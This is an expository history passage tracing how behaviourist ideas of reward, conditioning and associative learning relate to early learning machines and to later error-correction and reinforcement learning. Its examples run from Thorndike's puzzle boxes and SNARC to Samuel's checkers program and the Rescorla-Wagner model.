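# Behaviourism and the Computer Model of Mind in the History of AI

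## Behaviourism and the computer model of mind

Behaviourism seeks to explain what people and animals do in terms of stimuli, responses and consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes it as immensely popular among psychologists from about the 1920s until the middle of the century, when cognitive science began to displace it. Cognitive science revived much of what behaviourists had rejected, above all the idea that a mind represents the world and works on its representations. Artificial intelligence was part of cognitive science from early on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* dates the field's origins to the mid-1950s and lists AI among its disciplines.

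AI grew up with the computer model of mind, which had won out over behaviourism. Yet the engineers who train today's chatbots talk about "reward" and "reinforcement", terms from behaviourist laboratories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, they adjust a model towards outputs that people, or a second model trained on their judgements, rate highly. A psychologist who studied rats in mazes in the 1930s would have understood that description without much trouble. Whether the engineers inherited the behaviourists' ideas, borrowed only their words or arrived at similar methods on their own depends partly on what the behaviourists believed, and they disagreed among themselves.

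### Puzzle boxes and salivating dogs

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, argued that two laws account for all learning. He based them on experiments in which he shut a hungry cat in a slatted box about 20 inches long, left food in sight outside and timed the cat's escape. In one box, a cat could open the door by clawing, biting or rubbing against a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor. A cat new to the box squeezed at gaps and clawed at whatever it could reach until it happened to catch the loop. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60, and took 7 on its twenty-fourth. Thorndike stressed that such declines were gradual, because a cat that had suddenly understood the latch should have become fast all at once and stayed fast. In another box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. Although licking has no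 natural connection with opening a door, the cats soon began licking as soon as he put them in.

His law of effect generalises from such cases. When satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike noted that a shock has a strong effect if it comes just as an animal starts down the wrong path, but little or none if it comes ten or twenty seconds later. Under his other law, the law of exercise, repetition alone strengthens a connection. According to Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, he later abandoned this law or left it a very minor role.

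Thorndike defined satisfaction by conduct rather than feeling. A satisfying state is one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to attain or keep. Postman saw that this definition could make the law of effect circular. If the only evidence that food satisfies a cat is that the cat repeats whatever brought the food, then satisfaction cannot also explain the repetition, and the law states only that an animal "does what it does because it does it". Postman thought that parody probably unfair, but he also found that Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to establish what counted as rewarding independently of the learning experiment. One way to do this is to find out what an animal seeks in one setting and use the finding to predict what it will learn in another. An engineer who trains a program avoids this particular circularity by fixing the rule for the reward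 before the learning starts.

In Thorndike's boxes, the food depended on what the cat did. *Conditioned Reflexes*, by the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927), describes a kind of learning in which one event comes to signal another, whatever the animal does. Pavlov moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so he could count the drops of saliva. When a dog heard a metronome that had become its signal for food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds and came to eleven drops in 45 seconds, with no food in sight. Food placed directly in the mouth started the flow within a second or two and needed no training. Pavlov called this inborn reaction an unconditioned reflex and the reaction to the metronome a conditioned one. Dogs have to learn even the sight of food as a signal. His colleague Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not salivate at bread or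 meat until they had eaten some on several occasions.

Psychologists now call Pavlov's procedure classical conditioning and Thorndike's procedure operant (or instrumental) conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* points out that classical conditioning is limited because it changes only the stimulus that provokes the dog's response, not the response itself. This does not obviously explain how an animal learns a new behaviour, such as working a latch.

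### Watson, Hull and Skinner

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, John Watson (1913) turned work of this sort into a manifesto. He wrote that psychology's goal was the "prediction and control of behavior" and that it should discard all reference to consciousness. He objected mainly to introspection, the method in which trained observers report on their own experience. When a psychologist could not reproduce an introspective result, colleagues blamed the psychologist's introspection, whereas chemists would look for a fault in the apparatus or the reagents. Watson expected such disputes to still be running in two hundred years. His own kind of psychology, once finished, would make it possible to predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. He admitted that this was "crass and raw in the extreme". Crump (2021), in the textbook chapter *Behaviorism*, is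 harsher, comparing Watson's system to speculative fiction because it made grand claims but had no worked-out laws.

Clark Hull, at Yale, spent decades trying to write the laws down. In the version that Hull (1949), in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, published, the tendency of a stimulus S to evoke a response R is a product:

$$ {}_SE_R = D \times V \times K \times J \times {}_SH_R $$

Here D is drive, which depends on such things as hours without food; V reflects the intensity of the stimulus; K is incentive, which grows with the weight of the food; and J shrinks as the reward comes later. The last term is habit strength, which grows with the number N of evenly spaced reinforcements:

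$$ {}_SH_R = 1 - 10^{-aN} $$

If the constant a were 0.03, for illustration, habit strength would reach about 0.5 after ten reinforcements, 0.75 after twenty and 0.94 after forty, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Because habit strength is multiplied by drive, a rat with a strong habit but hardly any drive will hardly respond. Habit strength cannot be observed, but Hull justified using the concept on the grounds that it connected quantities that can be. He used hours of deprivation, grams of food and counts of trials to predict how quickly the animal responds and how long it persists once the food stops.

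B. F. Skinner rejected this middle layer. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) raised the same objection to explanations by changes in the nerves, by mental events and by theoretical constructs like Hull's. He argued that they postpone the work of explanation, though he did not deny that the events might occur. Someone who says that a rat presses a lever because it expects food must then explain the expectation, which is at least as hard. Skinner proposed studying the rate of responding, which rises as an animal learns, falls when reinforcement stops, and can be steady enough that a pigeon keeps up four or five thousand responses an hour for fifteen hours. One of his rats, whose record Crump reproduces, pressed a food-delivering lever only four times in about two hours, and then close to a hundred times in the next half hour. Skinner thought that such a measure left little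 need for terms like "excitatory potential".

His objection is sound against explanations that merely rename the behaviour, but it has less force against Hull, whose hidden variables had numerical values and could be shown to be wrong. Hull's system never predicted behaviour in any general way, as Crump reports, though its example encouraged psychologists to write their theories as mathematics. Edward Tolman, who also counted himself a behaviourist, went further than Hull and eventually attributed mental maps to rats.

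### What "behaviourism" can mean

Because behaviourists disagreed so much with one another, a claim that AI is or is not "behaviourist" means little unless the reader knows which doctrine the speaker has in mind.

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that private mental states cannot serve as scientific evidence, because only their owner can inspect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule more broadly, so that it also forbids theories of internal information processing. Psychological behaviourism is the causal claim that external stimuli, responses, the history of learning and, for some behaviour, reinforcement are enough to explain what an animal does, with no final appeal to anything mental. A scientist can accept the narrower rule about evidence and reject the causal claim, for example by believing that rats carry maps in their heads but accepting only their turns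 in a maze as evidence. Philosophers have also defended analytical behaviourism, which concerns the meaning of words. It holds that to say a woman believes it is raining is to say how she is disposed to act, for instance by taking an umbrella. Skinner's "radical" behaviourism drew on all three.

Associationism is much older than behaviourism. It holds that learning consists of forming and adjusting links between events, ideas or responses through experience. For David Hume, in the eighteenth century, the links were between ideas. If someone has often come across salt and pepper together, the thought of one leads directly to the thought of the other, with no rule in between. Watson wanted to exclude such private thoughts from psychology. The behaviourists kept the links but replaced Hume's experiences and ideas with physical stimuli and outward movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy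 therefore describes psychological behaviourism as "associationism without appeal to inner mental events".

It is therefore possible to hold associationism or psychological behaviourism without the other, and this is common in AI. A researcher who trains a network by adjusting its connections, and then searches inside it for representations of colour or grammar, is close to associationism about learning but is not a psychological behaviourist. Showing that some behaviour cannot be explained without inner states refutes psychological behaviourism but not Hume's associationism. Refuting Hume requires an argument that thoughts have a structure that associations alone cannot supply.

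The information-processing view holds that the mind contains representations and runs procedures on them, as a computer program does. For example, a girl adding 47 and 38 adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1 and adds it to 4 and 3. This procedure explains how she can get 85 for a sum she has never seen, and why a child who forgets to carry gets 75 rather than a random number. Her history of practice and praise explains neither result without some account of how she does the sums. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes much of cognition as "formal computations over mental representations", where "formal" means that the steps depend on the shape of the symbols and not on what they stand for. Noam Chomsky took the same approach to language, which he explained by mental grammars made of rules, whereas behaviourists had explained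 it by learned habits.

### Metaphors, models and tools

Ideas that move between psychology and engineering can serve as metaphors, models or tools, and what counts as evidence for or against them depends on how they are used.

Someone who uses a metaphor points out a likeness and commits to little else. Pavlov compared an inborn reflex to a private telephone line, which is always connected, and a conditioned reflex to a call that must be connected at the central exchange. The comparison helps a reader see that both kinds of reflex reach the same result by different routes, and the absence of an operator in the cortex would not refute it.

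A model's parts are supposed to correspond to something in the thing modelled, and the model as a whole can be wrong. Hull's equations were a model in this sense. He expected them to need continual revision, and by 1949 he had dropped part of one postulate as empirically erroneous and increased the number of postulates from sixteen to eighteen.

Crump offers YouTube's recommendation system as a modern case of behaviourist tactics. The system uses records of past viewing to predict which video will keep a person watching, and its engineers needed no agreed theory of cognition to build it. Daily viewing reached a billion hours in 2017, ten times the 2012 level. Crump credits the predictive algorithms, though a growing audience presumably accounts for part of the rise. The increase is evidence about how well the system works, but it is not evidence that viewers' minds work the same way.

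The same mathematics can serve in more than one of these roles. A psychologist may use an equation to model how dogs learn, and an engineer may put the same equation in a program because it improves the program's backgammon. The program's success does not confirm that dogs learn this way, and the program would play just as well if the psychologist's theory turned out to be wrong.

### The terms of machine learning

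Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system adjusts itself through experience, instead of having programmers write out its behaviour in full. In supervised learning, the experience includes the correct answers. A boy practising his spelling against an answer sheet writes "recieve", looks at the sheet and sees both that he is wrong and what he should have written. A supervised learning program does the same with, for example, photographs that people have labelled, changing itself a little each time to bring its output closer to the label.

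In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its actions to increase a number called the reward signal, without being told which actions are correct. A man who has just moved to a city learns how to get to work in a similar way. He tries different routes, and each morning he learns only how many minutes the journey took. He can find the best route only by sometimes leaving the one he knows, at the risk of arriving late. The definition of reward doesn't require the program to feel anything, just as Thorndike's definition of satisfaction didn't require an observer to know what the cat felt.

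Supervised learning and reinforcement learning both train a neural network by changing its weights. Suppose a woman chooses films on the advice of two friends and trusts Ana more than Ben, so she multiplies Ana's score by 0.7 and Ben's by 0.3 and adds the results. Ana gives a film 8 and Ben gives it 4, so she expects a 6.8. After watching it, she thinks it deserves a 4, so next time she gives Ana's score a little less weight and Ben's a little more. A neural network consists of simple units that combine numbers in roughly this way and pass the results to further units. The weights are the multipliers on the connections between units, and a large language model has billions of them. The two methods use different information to change the weights, so engineers can apply both to a single network. They usually train a chatbot first to predict the next word of existing text, where the text itself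 supplies the right answer, and then use reinforcement learning.

Thorndike had already located the strength of a habit in the connections between nerve cells. He called it the "intimacy" of the synapse, meaning whatever makes a nerve current more likely to pass to one cell than to another, and he left its physical nature open. A weight in a neural network does a similar job, but showing that the psychology influenced the machines requires finding people who read the former and then built the latter.

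## How reward and punishment were built into early learning machines

Clark Hull wrote about conditioning and helped to build machines that showed it. In 1929 he and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, published a preview of an electrical device that behaved like one of Pavlov's dogs. Cordeschi (1991) explains the wiring in *The Discovery of the Artificial*. Push buttons stood for stimuli and a lamp for the response. The "food" button always lit the lamp, while the "bell" button at first did nothing. Holding down the bell button for a couple of seconds warmed a U-shaped tube of toluene, and the expanding liquid pushed up a column of mercury until it closed a switch. If somebody then pressed the food button, current ran through that switch and warmed a second tube, whose mercury connected the bell button to the lamp. The device stored the association as heat, so the bell button could then light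 the lamp on its own, at least until the tube cooled. The device had no reward, because Hull and Baernstein were copying classical conditioning.

They thought that an engineer could combine such units into a machine capable of "true trial and error learning". In the same year another psychologist, J. M. Stephens, proposed a mechanical test of Thorndike's law of effect. Douglas Ellson got furthest, in 1935, with an iron pendulum hung among three electromagnets, X, Y and Z. Their initial strengths were 100, 70 and 30, and the goal was Z, the weakest. The pendulum swung to whichever magnet was strongest. If it reached X or Y, an automatic device cut that magnet's strength by 30, though the magnet regained part of that strength before the next round. If it reached Z, Z's strength rose by 10. In the first round the pendulum went to X, X, Y, X and Y before it reached Z on the sixth try. It needed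 four tries in the second round, two in the third and one in the fourth.

Hull had worked out the same run of six, four, two and one on paper in 1930, for an imaginary organism that obeyed his principles. Ellson had designed the machine around Hull's assumptions, so the match is only a check on Hull's deductions and could not show that any animal learns this way.

In 1935 Stevenson Smith, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his fellow researcher Thomas Ross, a student there, demonstrated a mechanical rat, a foot-long device that ran on three wheels through a 40-foot maze with twelve forks. At each fork it tried the right-hand branch first. If it bumped into a dead end, it backed up, took the left branch and set a tab on a rotating disk. The tabs, one for each fork, were its only memory, and they guided it through the second run without a mistake. The bump served as a punishment,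 and the only reward was an open track.

Smith boasted that no living creature could be relied on, as the mechanical rat could, to run a maze perfectly after one practice. He was right, and this makes the machine a poor model of animals, because Thorndike's cats got faster only gradually. *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* (*Popular Science*, 1935) reported that the device was supposed to show how automatic reflexes differ from thinking. According to Cordeschi, Ross wrote in 1938 that a learning machine proves only that a machine can learn, since very different mechanisms can produce the same result.

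Hull dropped his plans for machines around the middle of the decade, and he gives no reason in the published parts of his notebooks. Work on such machines continued after the war, when Grey Walter built his well-known electric "tortoises." Walter regarded Ross as his precursor.

### Turing, Shannon and Minsky

In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computing machine. The machine has a table that lists what to do in each situation, but some entries are missing. When it reaches a gap, it picks an entry at random, writes it in tentatively and acts on it. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. For example, if the machine has filled five gaps since the last signal and the fifth entry sends it into a wall, the pain signal cancels all five, even if the first four were sensible.

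Turing's scheme lacks the graded strengths of Thorndike's law of effect. Turing did little more with it, according to Andrew Barto's article *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Barto is one of the founders of the modern field, and his textbook with Richard Sutton, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes Turing's design as working along the lines of the law of effect. That description is fair, but it isn't evidence that Turing got the idea from Thorndike, since he hardly needed psychology to know about pleasure and pain.

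The case for borrowing is stronger for Anthony Oettinger, a recent Harvard graduate who wrote learning programs for EDSAC, an early computer at the University of Cambridge. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, records that Oettinger read about learning in psychology, biology, philosophy and mathematics before he published his results in 1952. One of his programs took a number as the stimulus and produced another as the response. A person then entered a third number to show approval or disapproval, which changed the stored values that determined the program's response to a stimulus. Oettinger used random fluctuations so that the program could make mistakes, because without them it might never produce a new response for the trainer to approve. The stored values also decayed, so the program slowly forgot what it had learned.

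Oettinger compared his program's habits to conditioned reflexes. The term is Pavlov's, though learning from approval that depends on the response is Thorndike's kind of learning. Oettinger admitted he had hoped for better results. A year later, the London computer builders Andrew and Kathleen Booth used the phrase "machine learning" in a textbook and likened one variety of it to teaching a dog by reward and punishment. They suggested that a trainer could teach a program that started by printing random digits to print π. Mendon-Plasek thinks they took their examples from Oettinger without saying so.

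Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone's laboratories, returned to mazes with Theseus, a mechanical mouse he demonstrated in 1952. It had a wooden body on three wheels, copper whiskers, and a bar magnet inside. A second magnet under the floor pulled it along. When the whiskers touched a wall, the lower magnet backed up, turned the mouse 90 degrees and moved forward again. The Cybernetic Zoo website's page on Theseus lists 40 relays, or electrically operated switches, for controlling these movements and another 50 for memory. The maze was five squares by five, according to Sugimoto's (2010) Japanese study of Shannon's maze-searching machines. Fifty relays would therefore allow two for each square, enough to record one of four directions.

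Once the mouse, Theseus, had reached the goal, the relays held the successful route, much as the mechanical rat's disk had done, and the mouse could run the maze without error. Barto classes this as a kind of reinforcement learning. That seems too broad a use of the term, because reaching the goal stored a route and did not slightly strengthen any tendency.

Marvin Minsky, later a founder of AI, built something closer to Thorndike's theory. In the summer of 1951, he and Dean Edmonds, both graduate students at Princeton, assembled SNARC, the Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculator, at Harvard. It had 40 artificial neurons and was about as big as a grand piano. Minsky explained how it learned in an interview for Web of Stories. Each neuron had a knob, like a volume control, that set the probability that an incoming signal would produce an outgoing one. When a neuron fired, a capacitor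 held a charge that drained over a few seconds. If the machine had done something the experimenter liked, the experimenter pressed a button. A motor then pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs, but a magnetic clutch connected the chain only to the knobs of neurons that had fired recently. The more recently a neuron had fired, the further its knob turned.

SNARC therefore had two memories. The charge on the capacitors recorded which neurons had just been active, and the knobs recorded what past rewards had reinforced. Akst (2019) notes in *Machine, Learning, 1951* that an outside circuit could deliver the reward instead of a person. Minsky wired the neurons together at random and set the machine to run a copy of one of Shannon's mazes. It learned some things slowly and failed to learn others, and after a few experiments he concluded that the theory "wasn't good enough".

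Minsky's work on SNARC clearly drew on psychology. MIT's list of his publications includes a January 1952 report on the machine, written at Harvard's Psychological Laboratories and titled *A Neural-Analogue Calculator Based upon a Probability Model of Reinforcement*. He used "reinforcement" again in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain-model problem* (1954). The thesis also discussed secondary reinforcement, the psychologists' term for the process by which something that has regularly accompanied food, such as a click, becomes rewarding in itself.

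### One line of algebra

In 1951, the year of SNARC, the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a rule for learning from reward that fits on one line. If an animal makes some response with probability p, and a reward follows, the new probability is

$$ p' = p + a(1 - p) $$

where a is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The term 1 − p is the distance still to go before the response becomes certain, and each reward closes the same fraction of it. Suppose that a rat turns left at a junction one time in five, so p = 0.2, and that a = 0.3. After one rewarded left turn, p becomes 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. After a second it becomes 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.608, and after a third about 0.726. The gains shrink from 0.24 to 0.168 to about 0.118, since there is less and less left to learn.

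Multiplying the remaining distance by 1 − a at every step gives the result of n rewards directly:

$$ 1 - p_n = (1 - a)^n (1 - p_0) $$

Hull's curve for habit strength has the same shape. With Hull's constant at 0.03, each reinforcement closes about 6.7 per cent of the remaining gap to the maximum. Habit strength could not be observed directly, whereas Bush and Mosteller's p is the probability of the behaviour itself. An experimenter can estimate p by counting left turns, and a programmer can use it directly in a machine.

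Later researchers used such rules, though not all of them got the idea from psychology. Starting in 1973, Sutton and Barto report, economists borrowed Bush and Mosteller's theory directly and applied it to standard economic models. Engineers were meanwhile studying "learning automata", simple devices that raise or lower the probabilities of their actions in response to rewards. That work began with the Russian mathematician M. L. Tsetlin in the 1960s, and Sutton and Barto describe at least some of it only as "foreshadowed" by the psychologists.

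In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network on a digital computer and trained it by trial and error. A learning rule they called a "modifier" changed the stored strengths of the connections between the network's units. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto says the program used an algorithm based on instrumental conditioning. He calls it the earliest machine learning on a digital computer, to the best of his knowledge, although Oettinger's program was two years older. Barto compares the network's units to the "hedonistic neurons" that Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, later proposed. Klopf supposed that each neuron obeys its own law of effect, by which its connections change so that it gets more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain.

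### Checkers and the problem of credit

All these machines were rewarded or punished fairly soon after they acted. But a checkers player may make a bad move early on and not lose until half an hour later. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, dealt with the delay by learning to predict how well a game was going.

The program evaluated a board with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, a formula that combines measurable features of the position, such as the difference in the number of pieces. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of the search and worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose it can make move A or move B. The opponent has two replies to each, which lead to positions scored 6 and 1 after A, and 4 and 3 after B. The opponent would choose the 1 after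 A and the 3 after B, so the program plays B, and the present position gets a "backed-up score" of 3.

Suppose that the formula gives the present position a score of 5 when applied directly, but looking ahead gives 3. The program then changes the formula to bring its direct score closer to 3. Samuel wrote that he was trying to make the score of the current position "look like" the score of the position at the end of the likeliest line of play. The procedure needed no human to grade the moves, and the program could practise against itself. The program stored the formula and learned by changing the weight of each feature in it.

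A scoring formula could become perfectly consistent, yet useless, by giving every position a score of zero. The scores therefore have to be tied to success in the game. Samuel's program tied them to piece advantage, which, as Barto notes, is closely associated with winning. Piece advantage thus largely served as a reward signal.

Minsky named the general difficulty the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the young field. The problem is how to divide the credit for a success, or the blame for a failure, among the many decisions that may have led to it. Turing's pain signal assigned equal blame to every recent decision. SNARC's leaking capacitors gave more credit to the most recent events. This is a sensible guess for a rat pressing a lever, but a poor one for a checkers player who lost the game on the tenth move and played well afterwards.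 With Samuel's method, a bad tenth move can show up as a drop in the score soon after the program makes it, long before the game ends.

Psychologists had a similar idea, called secondary reinforcement. A strong position in checkers could reward the player before the win itself, just as a click that precedes food can reward a hungry rat. Minsky pointed out the likeness in his survey. Samuel, though, mentioned neither Minsky's work nor animal learning. Sutton and Barto think he probably started from Shannon's 1950 suggestion that a chess program might improve by adjusting its own evaluation of positions. The central idea of the most successful learning program of its time therefore seems to have come from thinking about games. Samuel's method was also a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction towards a later one.

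### How trial and error dropped out

Farley and Clark soon moved from trial and error to pattern classification. Near the end of their 1954 paper, they hoped that a more complex modifier would lead to "systems which effect classification and generalizations", and their next paper, in 1955, dealt entirely with how their network classified patterns and generalised to new ones. Most work on neural networks made the same shift. According to Barto, genuine trial-and-error learning largely disappeared from machine learning research until the modern revival, partly because researchers mistook error correction for it.

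Error correction and evaluation are easy to confuse. Suppose that a woman bakes bread in an unfamiliar oven with the dial set to 180 degrees. If a baker tells her that it should have been 220, she knows that her setting was 40 degrees too low. This is error correction, the basis of supervised learning. If instead her neighbour eats a slice and gives the loaf six out of ten, she has an evaluation. The neighbour never saw the dial and may know nothing about ovens. She cannot tell from the score whether the oven was too hot or too cool, or whether any setting would have earned a seven. She has to bake another loaf at a different temperature and compare, and when she finds a setting that earns a nine, she has to remember it for that kind of bread.

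The baker's method is quicker when a baker is available, but the neighbour's verdict is useful in the many cases where people can recognise a good result without knowing the right answer. The phrase "trial and error" obscures this difference, because the neighbour supplies no error in this sense. In Communications of the ACM, Barto says that "trial-and-evaluation" would be a better name.

His best example of the confusion is a rule that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960, which changes a network's weights according to the gap between its output and the correct output. They compared it to a boss who "continually seeks a better worker by trial and error experimentation", but their rule works like the baker, because it computes which way to change each weight. Sutton and Barto add that Widrow and Hoff, and Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of a network called the perceptron,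 used the language of rewards and punishments for systems that learned from labelled examples. In these cases, engineers kept using the behaviourists' vocabulary after they had stopped using the mechanism it described.

Confusion is a weaker explanation for Farley and Clark's change of course, since the 1954 passage reads like a statement of what they wanted to do next. There was a good reason to turn to recognition. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, asked in 1955 how a dog can treat every ringing of a bell as the same signal when no two ringings send the same impulses to its brain. Mendon-Plasek quotes him as one of a group of researchers who saw picking out what matters in a stimulus as a central problem. Theories of conditioning took for granted that the animal could recognise the bell, so a researcher who set reward aside to work on recognition may simply have been starting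 with what the psychologists had left out.

Barto also mentions that most AI research was turning away from learning altogether, towards programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Researchers came to regard trial and error as a typical "weak method", a general technique that uses little knowledge of the problem. This explanation fits Minsky's disappointment with SNARC better than the idea of confusion over terms does.

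A few researchers still built machines that learned by trial and error. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held beads whose colours stood for moves, and the operator drew a bead at random to choose the move. After the game, the operator added or removed beads in the boxes that had been used. If two of the ten beads in a box were red, the red move had a probability of 0.2, and adding three more red beads would raise it to 5/13, or about 0.38. In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied a related program, BOXES, to balancing a pole on a moving cart. The program learned only from a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. Widrow and a colleague had trained a machine on a version of this task in 1964, but it learned from a teacher who could already balance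 the pole. In 1973 Widrow tried trial-and-error learning, which he called "learning with a critic", in a system that learned blackjack from wins and losses, but he did not pursue it.

The revival began with Klopf, who argued from 1972 that researchers had lost something essential by concentrating on supervised learning. His idea of hedonistic neurons seemed odd, and the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether it had any merit. Barto joined the project in 1977, and Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, joined soon afterwards. They went back to the literature on animal learning and the early history of AI, and were surprised to find how little of the work on machine learning dealt with learning by trial and error.

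Sutton and Barto closed the gap they describe, and they have some reason to make it look wide. But they also write that their first work on temporal-difference learning drew heavily on Klopf and on theories of animal learning, and that they seem to have noticed its relationship to Samuel's checkers player and Minsky's survey only afterwards. This counts against a simple line of descent from Samuel and Minsky to their work.

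## How theories of conditioning became learning by prediction error

When Barto and Sutton read theories of animal learning in the late 1970s, many psychologists had come to think, unlike Thorndike and Hull, that an animal learns from an event only to the extent that it failed to predict the event. Engineers had been training machines on their errors since about 1960, using nearly the same formula as the psychologists. The two groups seem to have found it separately.

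### From Hebb's rule to error correction

Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, proposed in 1949 that whenever one nerve cell helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. He put this in words, and later researchers usually write it as

$$ \Delta w = \eta \, x \, y $$

Here w is the strength of the connection, Δw is the change in that strength, x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The formula applies associationism to nerve cells by linking cells that are active together. But it has no term for what the receiving cell should have done. If the cell fires when it should have stayed silent, the connections that made it fire grow stronger, and it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

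The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt dealt with this problem in the perceptron, which he described in *Psychological Review* in 1958. A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A trainer supplies the right answer. If the unit outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the weights of the active inputs go up, and if it outputs 1 when the answer is 0, they go down. If the output is right, the weights stay the same. In effect, this rule replaces Hebb's y with an error of +1, −1 or 0.

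Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff's rule of 1960 measures the error before the threshold, so a near miss leads to a smaller correction than a bad one:

$$ \Delta w_i = \eta \Big( d - \sum_j w_j x_j \Big) x_i $$

The correct output is d, and the sum is the machine's output. The change in a weight is the rate times the error times the input.

Suppose a plumber estimates how long a job will take by allowing 3 hours for each bath and 1 hour for each basin. For a house with two baths and one basin he predicts 7 hours, but the job takes 10, so the error is 3. He then changes each allowance by a rate of 0.1, times the error, times the number of those fixtures in the house. His allowance for a bath rises by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 hours, and his allowance for a basin rises by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 hours. He would now predict 8.5 hours for the same house, which halves the error. The bath allowance rises more because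 the house had two baths, and his allowance for boilers doesn't change because the house needed none.

An engineer can derive this rule from calculus alone. The squared error falls fastest when each weight changes in proportion to the error times its input, and Widrow and Hoff described their procedure as following the gradient of the squared error. Hebb's rule came from psychology, as did the perceptron's inventor. Widrow and Hoff talked of trial and error, but their formula needed no ideas from psychology.

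### Kamin's blocking effect

Psychologists turned to error correction because older theories could not explain blocking, an experimental result that Leon Kamin reported in 1968. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with rabbits, which close an inner eyelid when a puff of air hits the eye. An experimenter sounds a tone before each puff until the rabbit closes the eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then adds a light, so that both the tone and the light come before the puff. When the light later comes on by itself, the rabbit hardly responds. Rabbits with no earlier training on the tone learn to respond to the light without difficulty.

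The light came equally close to the puff in both groups, so closeness in time cannot be enough for learning. According to Kamin's explanation, which Pearce and Hall (1980) summarise, the puff has no effect on learning when the animal already fully associates it with another cue that is present. Put loosely, the puff no longer surprises the rabbit, though the theory does not require the rabbit to feel surprised.

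Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this idea into a formula. Each cue has an associative strength V, a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

$$ \Delta V = \alpha \Big( \lambda - \sum V \Big) $$

Here α is the rate of learning, λ (lambda) is the size of the outcome (say 1 for a puff and 0 for no puff), and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. In the full version, the rate is the product of two numbers, one for the cue and one for the outcome. Bush and Mosteller's rule of 1951 had almost the same form, but it subtracted only the strength of a single response. Blocking depends on subtracting the sum, because the cues then share a limited total.

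At a learning rate of 0.5, four pairings with the puff raise the tone's prediction of the puff from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375. When the light is added, the total prediction is 0.9375, which leaves an error of 0.0625. The light and the tone each gain half of that, about 0.03, which brings the total to 1, so the light gains nothing on later trials. In a rabbit without the earlier training, both cues start at 0, the error is 1 and the light gains 0.5 on its first trial. If the error were calculated separately for each cue, the light would gain 0.5 on its first trial with or without the earlier training, and there would be no blocking.

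This is close to Widrow and Hoff's rule if a present cue counts as an input of 1 and an absent cue as an input of 0. The associative strengths are then the weights, λ is the correct output and ΣV is the machine's output. An absent cue keeps its strength because its input is 0, which is also why the plumber's allowance for boilers did not change. The rules differ only slightly, in that Widrow and Hoff's inputs can have any size and, in the simplest version of their rule, all share one rate.

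By their own account, Sutton and Barto were the first to recognise this near identity, in a 1981 paper. Widrow and Hoff published eight years before Kamin reported blocking, so they cannot have taken the rule from Rescorla and Wagner. Sutton and Barto trace Rescorla and Wagner's central idea to Kamin and mention no debt to engineering. The match gives psychologists a reason they had lacked for why an animal might learn in this way. An animal that followed the rule would end up with weights that make its average squared error about as small as it can be for predictions that add up the cues.

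Rescorla and Wagner's theory is hard to place in the dispute over behaviourism. The sum ΣV is an expectation, the sort of thing Skinner wanted to keep out of explanations, but it is also a number that follows from the animal's history of trials, much like Hull's habit strength. The theory explained blocking without assuming that the rabbit notices the new light and searches its memory for what the light might mean.

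Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications to verbal learning, social psychology and even colour aftereffects, and conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential. Blocking is weaker evidence for the model than this influence might suggest. Pearce and Hall also describe a rival kind of theory, in which the new cue, rather than the puff, becomes ineffective. The rabbit might, for instance, stop attending to a light that provides no new information. This would also leave it unresponsive to the light, so psychologists need other experiments to decide between the explanations.

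### Errors for hidden units

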